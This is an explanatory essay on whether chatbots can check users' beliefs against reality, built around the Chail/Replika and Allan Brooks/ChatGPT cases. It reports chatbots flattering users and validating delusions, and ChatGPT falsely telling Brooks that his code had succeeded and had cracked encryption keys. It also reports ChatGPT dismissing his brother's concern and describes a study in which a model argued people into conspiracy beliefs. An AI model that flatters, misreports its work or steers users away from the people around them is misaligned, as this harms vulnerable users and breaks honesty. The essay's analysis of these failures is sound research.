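# Can AI chatbots check one another's grip on reality, and must the user be the final judge?

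## What it means to check a person's grip on reality

A person who hears a faint ringing at home will often ask others in the room whether they hear it too. If they do, the sound probably has a source in the house; otherwise, it may come from the listener's own ears. This is an everyday form of reality testing, which means comparing a belief with evidence or other people's experience to see whether it holds. People now also test their beliefs by asking chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether an invention would work, or whether a suspicion about a relative makes sense. Some then check the answer with a second chatbot, as the Canadian Allan Brooks did when he took ChatGPT's claims about his mathematics to Gemini.

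In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) describes asking her partner about a ringing noise because it might be her tinnitus getting worse. She adds that if someone denied seeing the mug in front of her, she would have to doubt either her own perception or whether the two of them could understand each other at all. Psychiatry uses the term "reality testing" more narrowly, for an individual's own capacity. Dictionary.com defines it as an objective evaluation of situations that lets a person tell the external world from the internal one, and notes that it is defective in certain psychoses. In the everyday practice, two people share the work, and a chatbot could in principle take the second person's place.

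In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, says he can convince a patient that the television is not talking to them because television only runs one way, whereas a chatbot really does answer. A chatbot cannot hear a ringing sound that a user describes, so although its answer looks like a second opinion, it has only the user's description to go on. Osler argues that it therefore tends to build on the user's own account.

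### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

A language model is a program that reads text and calculates, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, how likely that piece is to come next. It picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Engineers train the program to produce these probabilities by feeding it an enormous body of writing and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts that writing well.

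Those numbers normally stay fixed while people chat, but the text the model reads changes with each message. Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model the conversation history (the earlier messages on both sides) followed by the new message. The chatbot's own replies therefore become part of the text it reads. Suppose a user writes that his neighbour has been moving the garden fence at night, and the chatbot answers with advice on how to document it. From then on, both the user and the chatbot treat the moved fence as a fact in the history, and a reply that fits this history will easily do the same.

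A chatbot can fail to challenge a false premise even without a long conversation, though. Researchers sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages expressing symptoms of psychosis, such as paranoia or hallucinations, and 79 neutral messages of similar length and style, each on its own. Clinicians rated the replies. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Ostrożnie z rozmowami z ChatemGPT. Naukowcy dowiedli, że to może być niebezpieczne*, the free version was about 26 times as likely to answer inappropriately when a message expressed psychotic symptoms as when it was neutral, and the paid GPT-5 about eight times as likely. The researchers thought their test might understate the problem, because earlier messages shape later replies in real conversations.

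Cross-chat memory carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. The app keeps notes on old chats, or searches them for relevant passages, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in a passage Osler quotes that new conversations "build upon what it already knows about you". This is convenient for someone planning meals, but it removes an easy safeguard for someone who wants a belief checked, because a new chat no longer guarantees a fresh start. The fence that the user first mentioned in March may turn up in June as background. Memory consists mostly of what the user typed and what the chatbot wrote back, so more memory usually gives the chatbot a longer version of the same account.

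Outsiders can also find it hard to tell what prompted a chatbot's reply. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, read a transcript in which ChatGPT affirmed a patient's grandiose beliefs. They found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for supportive answers, but could not rule out that something in a separate chat had prompted ChatGPT's affirmations.

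### Why chatbots tend to agree

Training on text alone produces a program that can continue text but is not yet a usable conversation partner. Developers therefore train it further, often by having people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. They use a large number of these choices to train a separate scoring model, which predicts the reply a person would prefer. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

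This procedure rewards whatever the raters like. Raters like accuracy when they can recognise it, but often they can't, because they have no time to work through a proof or no way of knowing whether a stranger's brother really cheated him. A warm reply that agrees with the user then has an advantage over one that expresses doubt. Without anyone at the company wanting it, the chatbot can learn over many comparisons to lean towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes its replies less accurate.

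Claude's users supply some evidence for the first link in that chain. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the University of Toronto used an automated tool to search almost 1.5 million conversations for replies that could distort a user's sense of reality, beliefs or actions. Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favourably, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, though the finding doesn't show whether those ratings shaped Claude's training. Citing the same research, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) say in *Characterizing the spiral* that users actively sought validation and rarely used the chatbot for reality testing, so many of the people who might benefit from a check are not asking for one.

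Some models are more sycophantic than others. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after finding it overly sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the company has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The article also cites outside researchers who measured improvements in later models. A conversation from early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond in late 2026.

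### Two senses of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for two things. Conversational grounding is how speakers establish what they both understand and accept, for example by asking "which letter do you mean?" or reading an address back. Factual grounding ties a statement to a source outside the conversation, such as a document, a search result or a calculation.

Understanding a belief and checking it against evidence can each succeed while the other fails. Two friends may understand each other perfectly and both be wrong about the fence. A chatbot may look up a genuine land-registry plan for the wrong house because it never asked where the user lives. To check a belief, a chatbot often has to ask a clarifying question first. If it asks the user how he knows the fence has moved, he may realise that he never measured it, which is useful even if the chatbot can't look anything up.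 But if he answers that he measured it twice, only the plan or a measurement by someone else can test the belief further.

### "AI psychosis" and how often it occurs

Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions or other psychotic symptoms appear or get worse alongside chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and Torous and colleagues consider it a media label for several distinct phenomena. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Shah and Morrin point out that the estimate has not been peer reviewed, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives. The estimate also includes people whose illness may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. In *Characterizing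 Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having psychosis that chatbot use had worsened or set off. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless.

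A person in a first episode may have had psychiatric problems before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, and the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and set off new ones in only three. The count also includes only patients whose clinicians mentioned the chatbot in their notes, so it may well be too low. Bergson and colleagues say that their rate converges with OpenAI's figures, but this is hard to accept because they counted patients over forty months and OpenAI counted users in a single week. The first-episode finding is more interesting, even with numbers this small. Julia Sheffield, one of the study's authors, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that the reason is that early psychosis is confusing and people in it are "hungry for answers". If she is right, some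 of the people most at risk come to the chatbot with a real question about what is happening to them.

### Four conditions for a working check

Osler's partner is a good person to ask about the ringing. The partner has their own ears and does not have Osler's tinnitus. They will presumably admit it if they hear nothing, and Osler will presumably believe them. Put more generally, this gives four conditions for a check that works:

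1. The checker has information that does not come from the user.
2. The checker does not share the errors of the first system, whether that is a chatbot or a pair of ears.
3. The checker says so when it disagrees.
4. The user heeds the answer.

These conditions are a way to organize the cases, not an established theory. A check that fails one of them may still help.

How much outside information a checker needs depends on the belief. If a woman suspects that her brother has been taking money from their mother's account, a chatbot that has only her description can't determine whether she is right, however carefully it reasons. A cousin who has seen the bank statements can tell her she is wrong. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user writes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model's reply includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your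 thoughts." A model learns enough in training to reject that belief, but its training doesn't tell it whether the brother took the money.

The condition about errors matters most when one chatbot checks another. A man asks two chatbots whether a herbal tea is safe with his blood thinner. Both were trained on the same widely copied web page, which is wrong, and both answer yes. Suppose each chatbot gets one in ten yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is wrong in about one case in eighty. If they always get the same questions wrong, they always agree, and their answer is wrong in one case in ten, as if he had asked only one of them. Mistakes that tend to fall on the same questions are called correlated errors. Most real pairs of systems probably lie somewhere between these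 two extremes.

A checker can also find the error but, out of sycophancy, fail to report it. A retired engineer shows a chatbot her design for a motor that never needs fuel. The model calculates that her design would require the motor to put out more energy than it takes in, which is impossible. But its reply praises her originality and recommends "a closer look at the energy budget", so she leaves encouraged, without learning that the motor can't work.

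Finally, the user has to listen. A man believes a letter from his bank is forged. Two chatbots and his wife tell him it is genuine. He opens a third chat, rewords the question, and stops when he gets the answer he expected.

Shah and Morrin describe a real patient with a similar difficulty, a man in his thirties who was in a manic episode after heavy drug use. He declined an antipsychotic in the emergency department, citing advice from a chatbot, and later wrote that he had started to ignore all advice from family, friends and doctors. He put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or healthcare professional. It is unclear from his account whether he did this during the episode or after it. If it was during the episode, the second chatbot gave him advice he could already have had from the doctors in front of him.

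## Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai: a chatbot that builds on the user's account

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, a nineteen-year-old in a metal mask, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December chatting with Sarai, an artificial partner he had designed on the app Replika. Lucy Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* uses his case as its main example of how a person and a chatbot can sustain a delusion together.

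### What Sarai told him

When he sentenced Chail, the judge went through the messages between Chail and Sarai (Hilliard, 2023, *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail*). Chail joined Replika on 2 December. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. The prosecutor read Sarai's answers to the court, and Boing Boing's *Man who was ordered by his AI girlfriend to break into Windsor* (2023) quotes them from a newspaper report: "I'm impressed" and "Absolutely I do". On 13 December he asked whether Sarai thought he was mad, delusional, insecure or all three, and Sarai said it did not. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train to Windsor the same day.

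Some of Sarai's other replies did the opposite. When Chail wrote that he would probably die carrying out his purpose, Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 18 December he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through". A day later it told him their love was real. On Christmas Eve it promised never to let him die, but agreed that death would unite them. Each reply mostly suits the message before it, and together they show no consistent position.

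The reply about living may have mattered a great deal. Chail told the police that he had remembered it while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and then walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up the plan.

The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Nigel Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not think he was, and thought Chail still knew he was talking to a program. According to BBC News (2023), Blackwood told the court that people in the grip of very powerful psychosis don't seek to apologise. Christian Brown and a Dr Hafferty, who had both treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, thought he was psychotic. Despite disagreeing on the diagnosis, Blackwood and Brown both thought the chatbot's support might have encouraged him.

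Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by 25 December and that he was deluded in believing he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, and Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to be held in Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison.

The judge also considered whether Chail had tested his beliefs. Chail had on occasion, but the judge saw merit in Hafferty's view that he did not accept the results. On 13 December Chail asked directly about his own sanity, and Sarai did not disagree with him. On 18 December it told him accurately what it was, but he still expected to join it after death.

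The dates limit how much anyone can blame on Sarai. Chail formed his plan early in 2021, looked for a gun on the dark web and ordered the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Osler notes that people with delusions often do not act on them, and speculates that Sarai's confirmation may have helped Chail move from belief to action. But he had already begun to act before he met Sarai, so it is more plausible that the chatbot helped him keep going and settle on a date.

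### Osler's argument

Osler starts from distributed cognition, the theory that remembering or reasoning can take place across a person and the things that person relies on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook where others would recall it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who invented Otto in 1998, argued that the notebook is part of his memory.

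Osler gives Otto a chatbot instead, which keeps track of his favourite places in New York. One day it adds the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and Otto searches Manhattan for a place he seems to remember. On Osler's view, his remembering itself has gone wrong, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers. She calls this a distributed delusion, a false belief that a person and an AI system form and sustain together. Otto's chatbot introduced the error, whereas Chail brought his own to Sarai, which helped to sustain it and fill in the details.

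Her argument about reality testing starts with our reliance on other people. We ask them about events that need interpreting as well as about noises. A man who has quarrelled with a colleague tells a friend about it partly to hear that he understood the quarrel correctly. If the friend flatly rejects his version, he may begin to doubt it.

A chatbot can take the friend's place because it stores and organises thoughts as a notebook does and also answers like a conversation partner. Chail could have planned his attack in a diary, but it could not have told him that it loved him, as Sarai did. Osler thinks a chatbot can play this role even if users don't mistake it for a person, as long as they experience it as something like one and its fluent, knowledgeable replies make their belief feel less private.

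The chatbot then builds on whatever the user tells it. Osler imagines asking Claude how to get hold of a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the "difficult family situation" as real and suggests that she talk to her mother, read up on Swiss law or hire a lawyer. This advice is sensible if the inheritance exists, but a user who wrongly believes in it now has a plan for recovering it and a chatbot that seems to believe in it too.

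Claude cannot find out which is true, because it does not know Osler's mother and is not part of the world the two of them live in. Osler says readers who reject the theory about Otto can still accept the practical worry. This seems right, since the inheritance example does not depend on where a memory is located.

People face part of this difficulty too. A lawyer who hears about the vault for the first time has only the client's word, but she would soon ask for a document. A chatbot could do the same, so its failure to ask isn't explained by its being outside the user's world and unable to check the story.

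### Why she doubts that guardrails will be enough

Companies can train chatbots to flatter less, check facts and challenge users more often. Osler expects some of this to happen but doubts it will solve the problem. To be useful, a chatbot has to take some things on trust. Much of what people tell chatbots about their days is recorded nowhere, and much is interpretation, such as whether a partner behaved badly in a break-up. In *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (Nautilus, 2026), she imagines telling Claude that she is nervous about tomorrow's presentation. Claude has only her word that there is a presentation, but if it responded to every such remark by asking whether she had checked her calendar, she would stop using it.

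University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* quotes her stronger claim that AI systems lack the bodily experience and place in society needed to know when to go along with a user and when to push back. This is harder to accept, because OpenAI's sample reply about aircraft that steal thoughts pushes back at the right moment, and bodily experience would not have improved it. But she may well be right in the case of the quarrel with the colleague.

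Osler's other reason for doubt is commercial. Personal conversations build attachment, which brings users back. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports her view that less sycophancy would mean less engagement and so less profit. Users protested when the less flattering GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier". But OpenAI also withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Osler acknowledges that bad publicity puts pressure on companies too. Her commercial argument is therefore a prediction about which pressure will be stronger. Her point about missing information would apply even to a nonprofit's chatbot.

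### Cults and friends

People also confirm one another's false beliefs. A married couple can talk themselves into misremembering a holiday, and members of a cult may reinforce one another's beliefs constantly. Osler accepts this, but she tells Nautilus, "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket." Part of her argument is that finding a group that shares an unusual belief takes work or bad luck, while a chatbot is always available and already inclined to agree.

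That difference is smaller than it was, since people can also read conspiracy forums on their phones. Osler's point about perspective is better. Other people, even deluded ones, have their own contact with the world, whereas a conversation with a chatbot always centres on the user. If someone joins a group that expects a flood on Tuesday and the streets are dry on Wednesday, another member may point that out. A chatbot will have that information only if the user mentions it or the chatbot looks up the news.

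Unlike most cults, however, a chatbot has been trained on a great deal of writing by people who think the flood prophecy is nonsense. It can draw on that writing if its training or instructions lead it to disagree.

### When each side shifts the other

Psychiatrists use the term folie à deux for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues left her out of a meeting on purpose. She tells a chatbot, which tends to agree and lists ways in which teams exclude people. She feels surer and writes a more suspicious message. That message joins the conversation history, and the next reply fits the stronger suspicion. If this continues, it becomes a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user's messages and the chatbot's replies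 each strengthen the false belief expressed in the other. The chatbot plays the part of someone who holds the belief, but Dohnány and colleagues do not claim that it really believes anything.

They tested the loop with simulated users. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a worker with a given level of paranoia. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions. The two talked for ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across about 300 conversations, paranoia in either the simulated user or the chatbot raised paranoia in the other.

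The result is decent evidence that the model adapts to paranoia in its input. It is much weaker evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because a model playing a worried employee may be far easier to sway than a real employee. Other researchers have since measured longer conversations, some of them real. In their 2025 preprint, Dohnány and colleagues did not expect the risk to pass soon and thought more personalised chatbots might make it worse. In the published version, they write that it is unclear how common these loops are.

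In Osler's description, the user's account stays fixed and the chatbot builds on it. In the feedback loop that Dohnány's group describes, the user's belief changes too, so a chatbot that kept its own position would slow the escalation, even if it had no information about the colleagues. If Osler is right, that chatbot could still be helping with a false story, though more calmly. Both things can happen in one conversation, but Chail's case fits Osler's description better because his plan was largely complete before he started talking to Sarai.

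*Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) offers another reading of folie à deux, intended to add to the feedback loop explanation. It argues that user and chatbot share the outward form of a relationship but no belief. The chatbot's replies read as if someone were there, and a user who has become attached may explain away the absence of a real partner by deciding that the partner is real but somehow held back. Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that this is why disclaimers often fail. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but Chail's exchange of 18 December fits it uncomfortably well, since Sarai had told him plainly that it was a robot.

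### Private claims and claims anyone can check

Osler's examples of things a chatbot cannot check come from private life: her mother's money, her presentation, and what she did all day. Chail's belief that he was, or was becoming, a Sith Lord is different. The Sith are fictional villains in *Star Wars*, so anyone who knows the films can tell him that he isn't one without knowing anything else about him.

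Nautilus describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, while chatting with ChatGPT, that her dead brother had left a digital avatar through which she could resurrect him. ChatGPT told her "You're not crazy," even though it needed no private information about her brother to judge whether an avatar could bring him back to life. It would have needed such information only to judge whether he had left one.

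So Osler's main case gives little support to her strongest reason for doubting guardrails. Sarai could have disagreed with Chail without access to his world, by stating something widely known, and training can make a chatbot more likely to do that. The inheritance case is the harder problem, though it sounds far less alarming.

Public records can often be used to check part of a private claim. If the inheritance came from a grandfather who died in England, his will becomes a public record once probate is granted, and anyone can order a copy. A chatbot can't check what is in the Swiss vault, but it can tell the user how to find out whether the will mentions any money.

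Web search lets a chatbot check public claims, such as what Swiss inheritance law says or whether a company exists. This matters most for events after the chatbot's training ended. Search can also mislead, because the chatbot usually bases its query on the user's description, and a search for proof of a cover-up will find pages that allege one. Search alone changes little outside the public class of claims, since the web has no information about the mother's intentions or a colleague's tone of voice.

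A chatbot can check more of a user's private claims if the user is willing to share their own records. If it can read Osler's email, it might find a message from her manager asking her to give the presentation, which is independent evidence because the manager wrote it. An entry in her calendar would be weaker evidence, since she probably typed it herself. But an email confirming the meeting wouldn't establish whether the manager meant to humiliate her, which may be what worries her.

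Conspiracy theories are a useful test for the public class because people hold them stubbornly and much of the evidence is open to anyone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The researchers had instructed the model to answer each person's evidence and argue them out of the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by 20% on average in the group it argued with and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

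Here a chatbot did succeed as a check on belief. GPT-4 Turbo had information that did not come from the participants, and many of them heeded it, at least in part. But the researchers had decided in advance that it should disagree, so it never had to work out when to push back, which is the ability Osler says chatbots lack. The participants were also not in a psychotic episode, and their theories concerned public events rather than people close to them, such as their mothers.

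The same three researchers looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), by varying the model's instructions. Factual counter-evidence accounted for most of the effect, which largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade without such evidence. This supports the idea that a chatbot checks a belief best when it can supply facts of its own.

In 2026 Costello and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. With its safety limits removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.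 The model misled people much less when told to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation undid the new beliefs. Although all of these claims could be publicly checked, the same model could move people towards the truth or away from it, depending on its instructions.

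## Allan Brooks: one chatbot contradicts another

In May 2025 Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether his discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. He then asked Google's Gemini, which told him the discovery was almost certainly not real, and he came to believe Gemini. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reconstructed the case from his full chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints their article. Brooks, then 47, was a corporate recruiter outside Toronto who had not finished high school. He spent 300 hours over 21 days talking with ChatGPT, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply.

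### Fifty requests for a reality check

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He then remarked that mathematicians seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the reporters, thought the chatbot's tone changed here from straightforward to flattering. By midnight Brooks had begun a theory in which numbers change over time. He asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had no high-school diploma, it named other people without formal education, including Leonardo da Vinci.

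ChatGPT called the theory "chronoarithmics". When Brooks later misspelled it as "chromoarithmics" in messages to strangers, ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment, according to Futurism. It also proposed uses for the theory, above all breaking the encryption that protects payments and private messages. At first it wrote real programs for this. When they made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks, who had no training in programming, could not tell. The reporters showed the work to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. He found neither the formulas nor the programs persuasive, and said the text blurred the technical meanings of words with looser ones.

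Brooks kept having doubts. On 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only inside their conversation, which was very close to the truth. His lawyers reproduce the answer in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI. ChatGPT denied that it was role-playing and said that he had cracked 1,024-bit keys, that his code ran, and that he had spent late nights fixing it. None of this showed that the discovery was real outside the conversation. Brooks believed he had cracked the keys only because ChatGPT had told him so, and people can spend late nights fixing a program that runs but does nothing useful.

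### Gemini's two answers

Brooks used Gemini at work, where his employer paid for it. Hill and Freedman describe how he turned to it at the end, but Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, reports that he had tried it once before, while he was waiting for security agencies to answer his warnings. He put his theory to Gemini in what he later recognised as a leading way, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, his would be a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". This reply is conditional, so it doesn't endorse the theory, but it sounds like praise. When Brooks showed it to ChatGPT, ChatGPT agreed with it.

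On 24 May Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini and asked a more neutral, hypothetical question: if he had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems (which ask how to pack the most value into a limited space) with record efficiency, how likely was it that this was wrong? Gemini replied that the chance of a real discovery was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". More likely, it said, ChatGPT had misunderstood the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement.

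Brooks objected that ChatGPT had tested the results against real benchmarks, and Gemini said that this was false too. He took Gemini's objections to ChatGPT, which defended the work, then took that defence back to Gemini, which rejected it. After about half an hour of this, he accepted that Gemini was right. ChatGPT then conceded that none of the work was real and apologised.

That concession is weak evidence. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks while he believed in the theory, and after some resistance it agreed with him again once he had stopped believing in it. Gemini's argument was better evidence because it didn't depend on ChatGPT admitting anything.

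Gemini too had only Brooks's description to go on and had not examined his code. But a stranger could judge the claim. Specialists have tried for decades to break modern encryption, and chatbots are known to invent results, so an amateur who says he has broken it with a chatbot in a few weeks is very probably mistaken. Gemini estimated how plausible such a story is, whereas Tao had looked at the work and found something wrong with it. An amateur who really had made a breakthrough would probably have received the same discouraging answer from Gemini, and would have needed someone like Tao to check the work.

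### The newspaper's replay test

Hill and Freedman also tested whether other chatbots would have resisted the story better than ChatGPT did. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through the companies' interfaces for software developers. Unlike the ordinary apps, these let developers supply both sides of an earlier dialogue. The reporters took excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from different points in Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Each excerpt ended with a message from Brooks, and the models wrote the next reply. They presumably treated ChatGPT's earlier replies as their own.

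Claude and Gemini answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever the excerpt began. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day. Both models, like ChatGPT, confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

So one Google model helped to free Brooks from the belief, and another supported it when it read part of his history. The reporters explain in DT Next that the Gemini he consulted met the whole fantastical scenario in the first message, while ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. If they are right, starting without the chat history helped Brooks more than switching companies did. The replay also suggests that errors by different companies' chatbots may not be independent, because Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made the same mistake when they read the same messages.

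The models saw fewer than 20 messages from a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges, yet that was enough to produce this effect, perhaps because the excerpt already had the tone of the longer conversation. Toner says that chatbots are more likely to go wrong the longer an interaction lasts, which may still be true.

During the half-hour of relayed messages, Gemini also read ChatGPT's arguments, but it kept rejecting them. It received them as another system's claims, in a chat where it had already called the discovery nearly impossible. Models tend to stay consistent with the conversation history, which may have helped here because this one began with Gemini doubting the discovery. Whether a chatbot's own earlier replies accept false claims may therefore matter more than whether it sees those claims.

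But if Milton's account is right, a fresh start can't be the whole explanation. Gemini had not taken part in the ChatGPT conversation the first time Brooks asked it either, and it still gave him something close to praise. The second time, he changed his wording and asked directly for the odds that he was wrong. The neutral question may have mattered as much as the new chat. ChatGPT might have given the same answer as Gemini if asked the same neutral question in a new chat with its memory switched off, but that comparison is missing.

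Two journalists ran the replay as an informal test. In their article, they do not report how many excerpts they used, how often they repeated each one or how they decided that two replies were similar. The developer versions of the models may also behave differently from the apps, and Brooks may have used another version of Gemini. Both models date from 2025, and Anthropic told the reporters it was already working to make Claude treat users' theories more critically. Brooks is also a single case, and the public heard about him because he stopped believing the delusion. Someone whose second chatbot agreed with the first might still be deluded and unknown to the public.

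### Friends, a brother and silent experts

Brooks consulted people as well as chatbots. Early on, he sent screenshots to four old friends for an outside view, and they were enthusiastic. "You might be onto something!" wrote Louis, his best friend of twenty years, who later admitted he had been a little jealous. ChatGPT drew up business plans that included jobs for the friends. Osler is right that other people have their own contact with the world, but Louis had no experience with cryptography. He could judge the theory only by what Brooks passed on from ChatGPT.

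Brooks's older brother had better evidence about Brooks, though not about the mathematics. When he visited, he saw the state Brooks was in and told him to snap out of it. On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. In the reply reproduced by Tech Justice Law Project, ChatGPT said that the brother had not been there for the whole process. It also gave reasons why Brooks was not deluded, including that he had asked for peer review, verification and expert opinion. ChatGPT treated his requests for a check as evidence that he did not need one. By this time Brooks trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother.

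The experts knew enough to settle the matter, but hardly any answered. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers. Hill and Freedman mention one reply, from a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. Milton also mentions only one, from a cryptography expert who sent Brooks some puzzles to crack and then stopped writing. This may be the same person. Puzzles are a good test of such a claim because whoever sets them can check the solutions without trusting Brooks or ChatGPT.

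ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't replying because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably now watching him. He began to look through his curtains before he went out. Later that month, ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a message from aliens, and Brooks wrote to astronomers about it. This time the explanation for the silence was less convincing. He could understand why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but dozens of junior researchers did too. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), his certainty started to weaken when no one responded.

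So Brooks was already in serious doubt when he asked Gemini his neutral question. That doubt may explain why he accepted its verdict only five days after dismissing his brother's, and it makes it hard to tell how much Gemini's answer alone influenced him.

Hill and Freedman's article later helped a stranger in the same way. Michigan Public reported that a man in upstate New York, identified by his middle name, James, believed ChatGPT was alive and had spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. A few paragraphs into the article about Brooks, he realised that the same thing had happened to him. The reporters had never heard of James, but he could compare the pattern they described with his own experience.

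### A psychiatrist and a therapist disagree

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat for the reporters. She saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", including Brooks's grandiose ideas and the long hours he spent on ChatGPT without enough food or sleep. She also thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks rejected this, saying he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist, whom he began seeing in July, told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

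Vasan read what Brooks wrote during the episode, but only in a transcript. The therapist talked to him in person, but at least five weeks after he had given up the belief. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a false belief that persists against contrary evidence, and Brooks abandoned his after half an hour of argument between two chatbots. That supports the therapist's judgment, although Brooks had spent the previous weeks explaining away much contrary evidence.

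The disagreement affects how far the case generalises. If the therapist is right, Brooks could still weigh an answer he did not want, and his success with Gemini is weak evidence that a second chatbot would help people who can't, such as Shah and Morrin's patient who turned down an antipsychotic. If Vasan is right, a second chatbot persuaded a man in a manic episode, which would be more encouraging, though he is only one man and had kept asking whether he was wrong.

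### What Steven Adler found in the transcript

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcript with Brooks's permission and published the results in October 2025. He ran part of the transcript through classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Milton gives the figures as 86% and 91% and says they come from one conversation of more than 200 messages, so they do not describe the whole three weeks.

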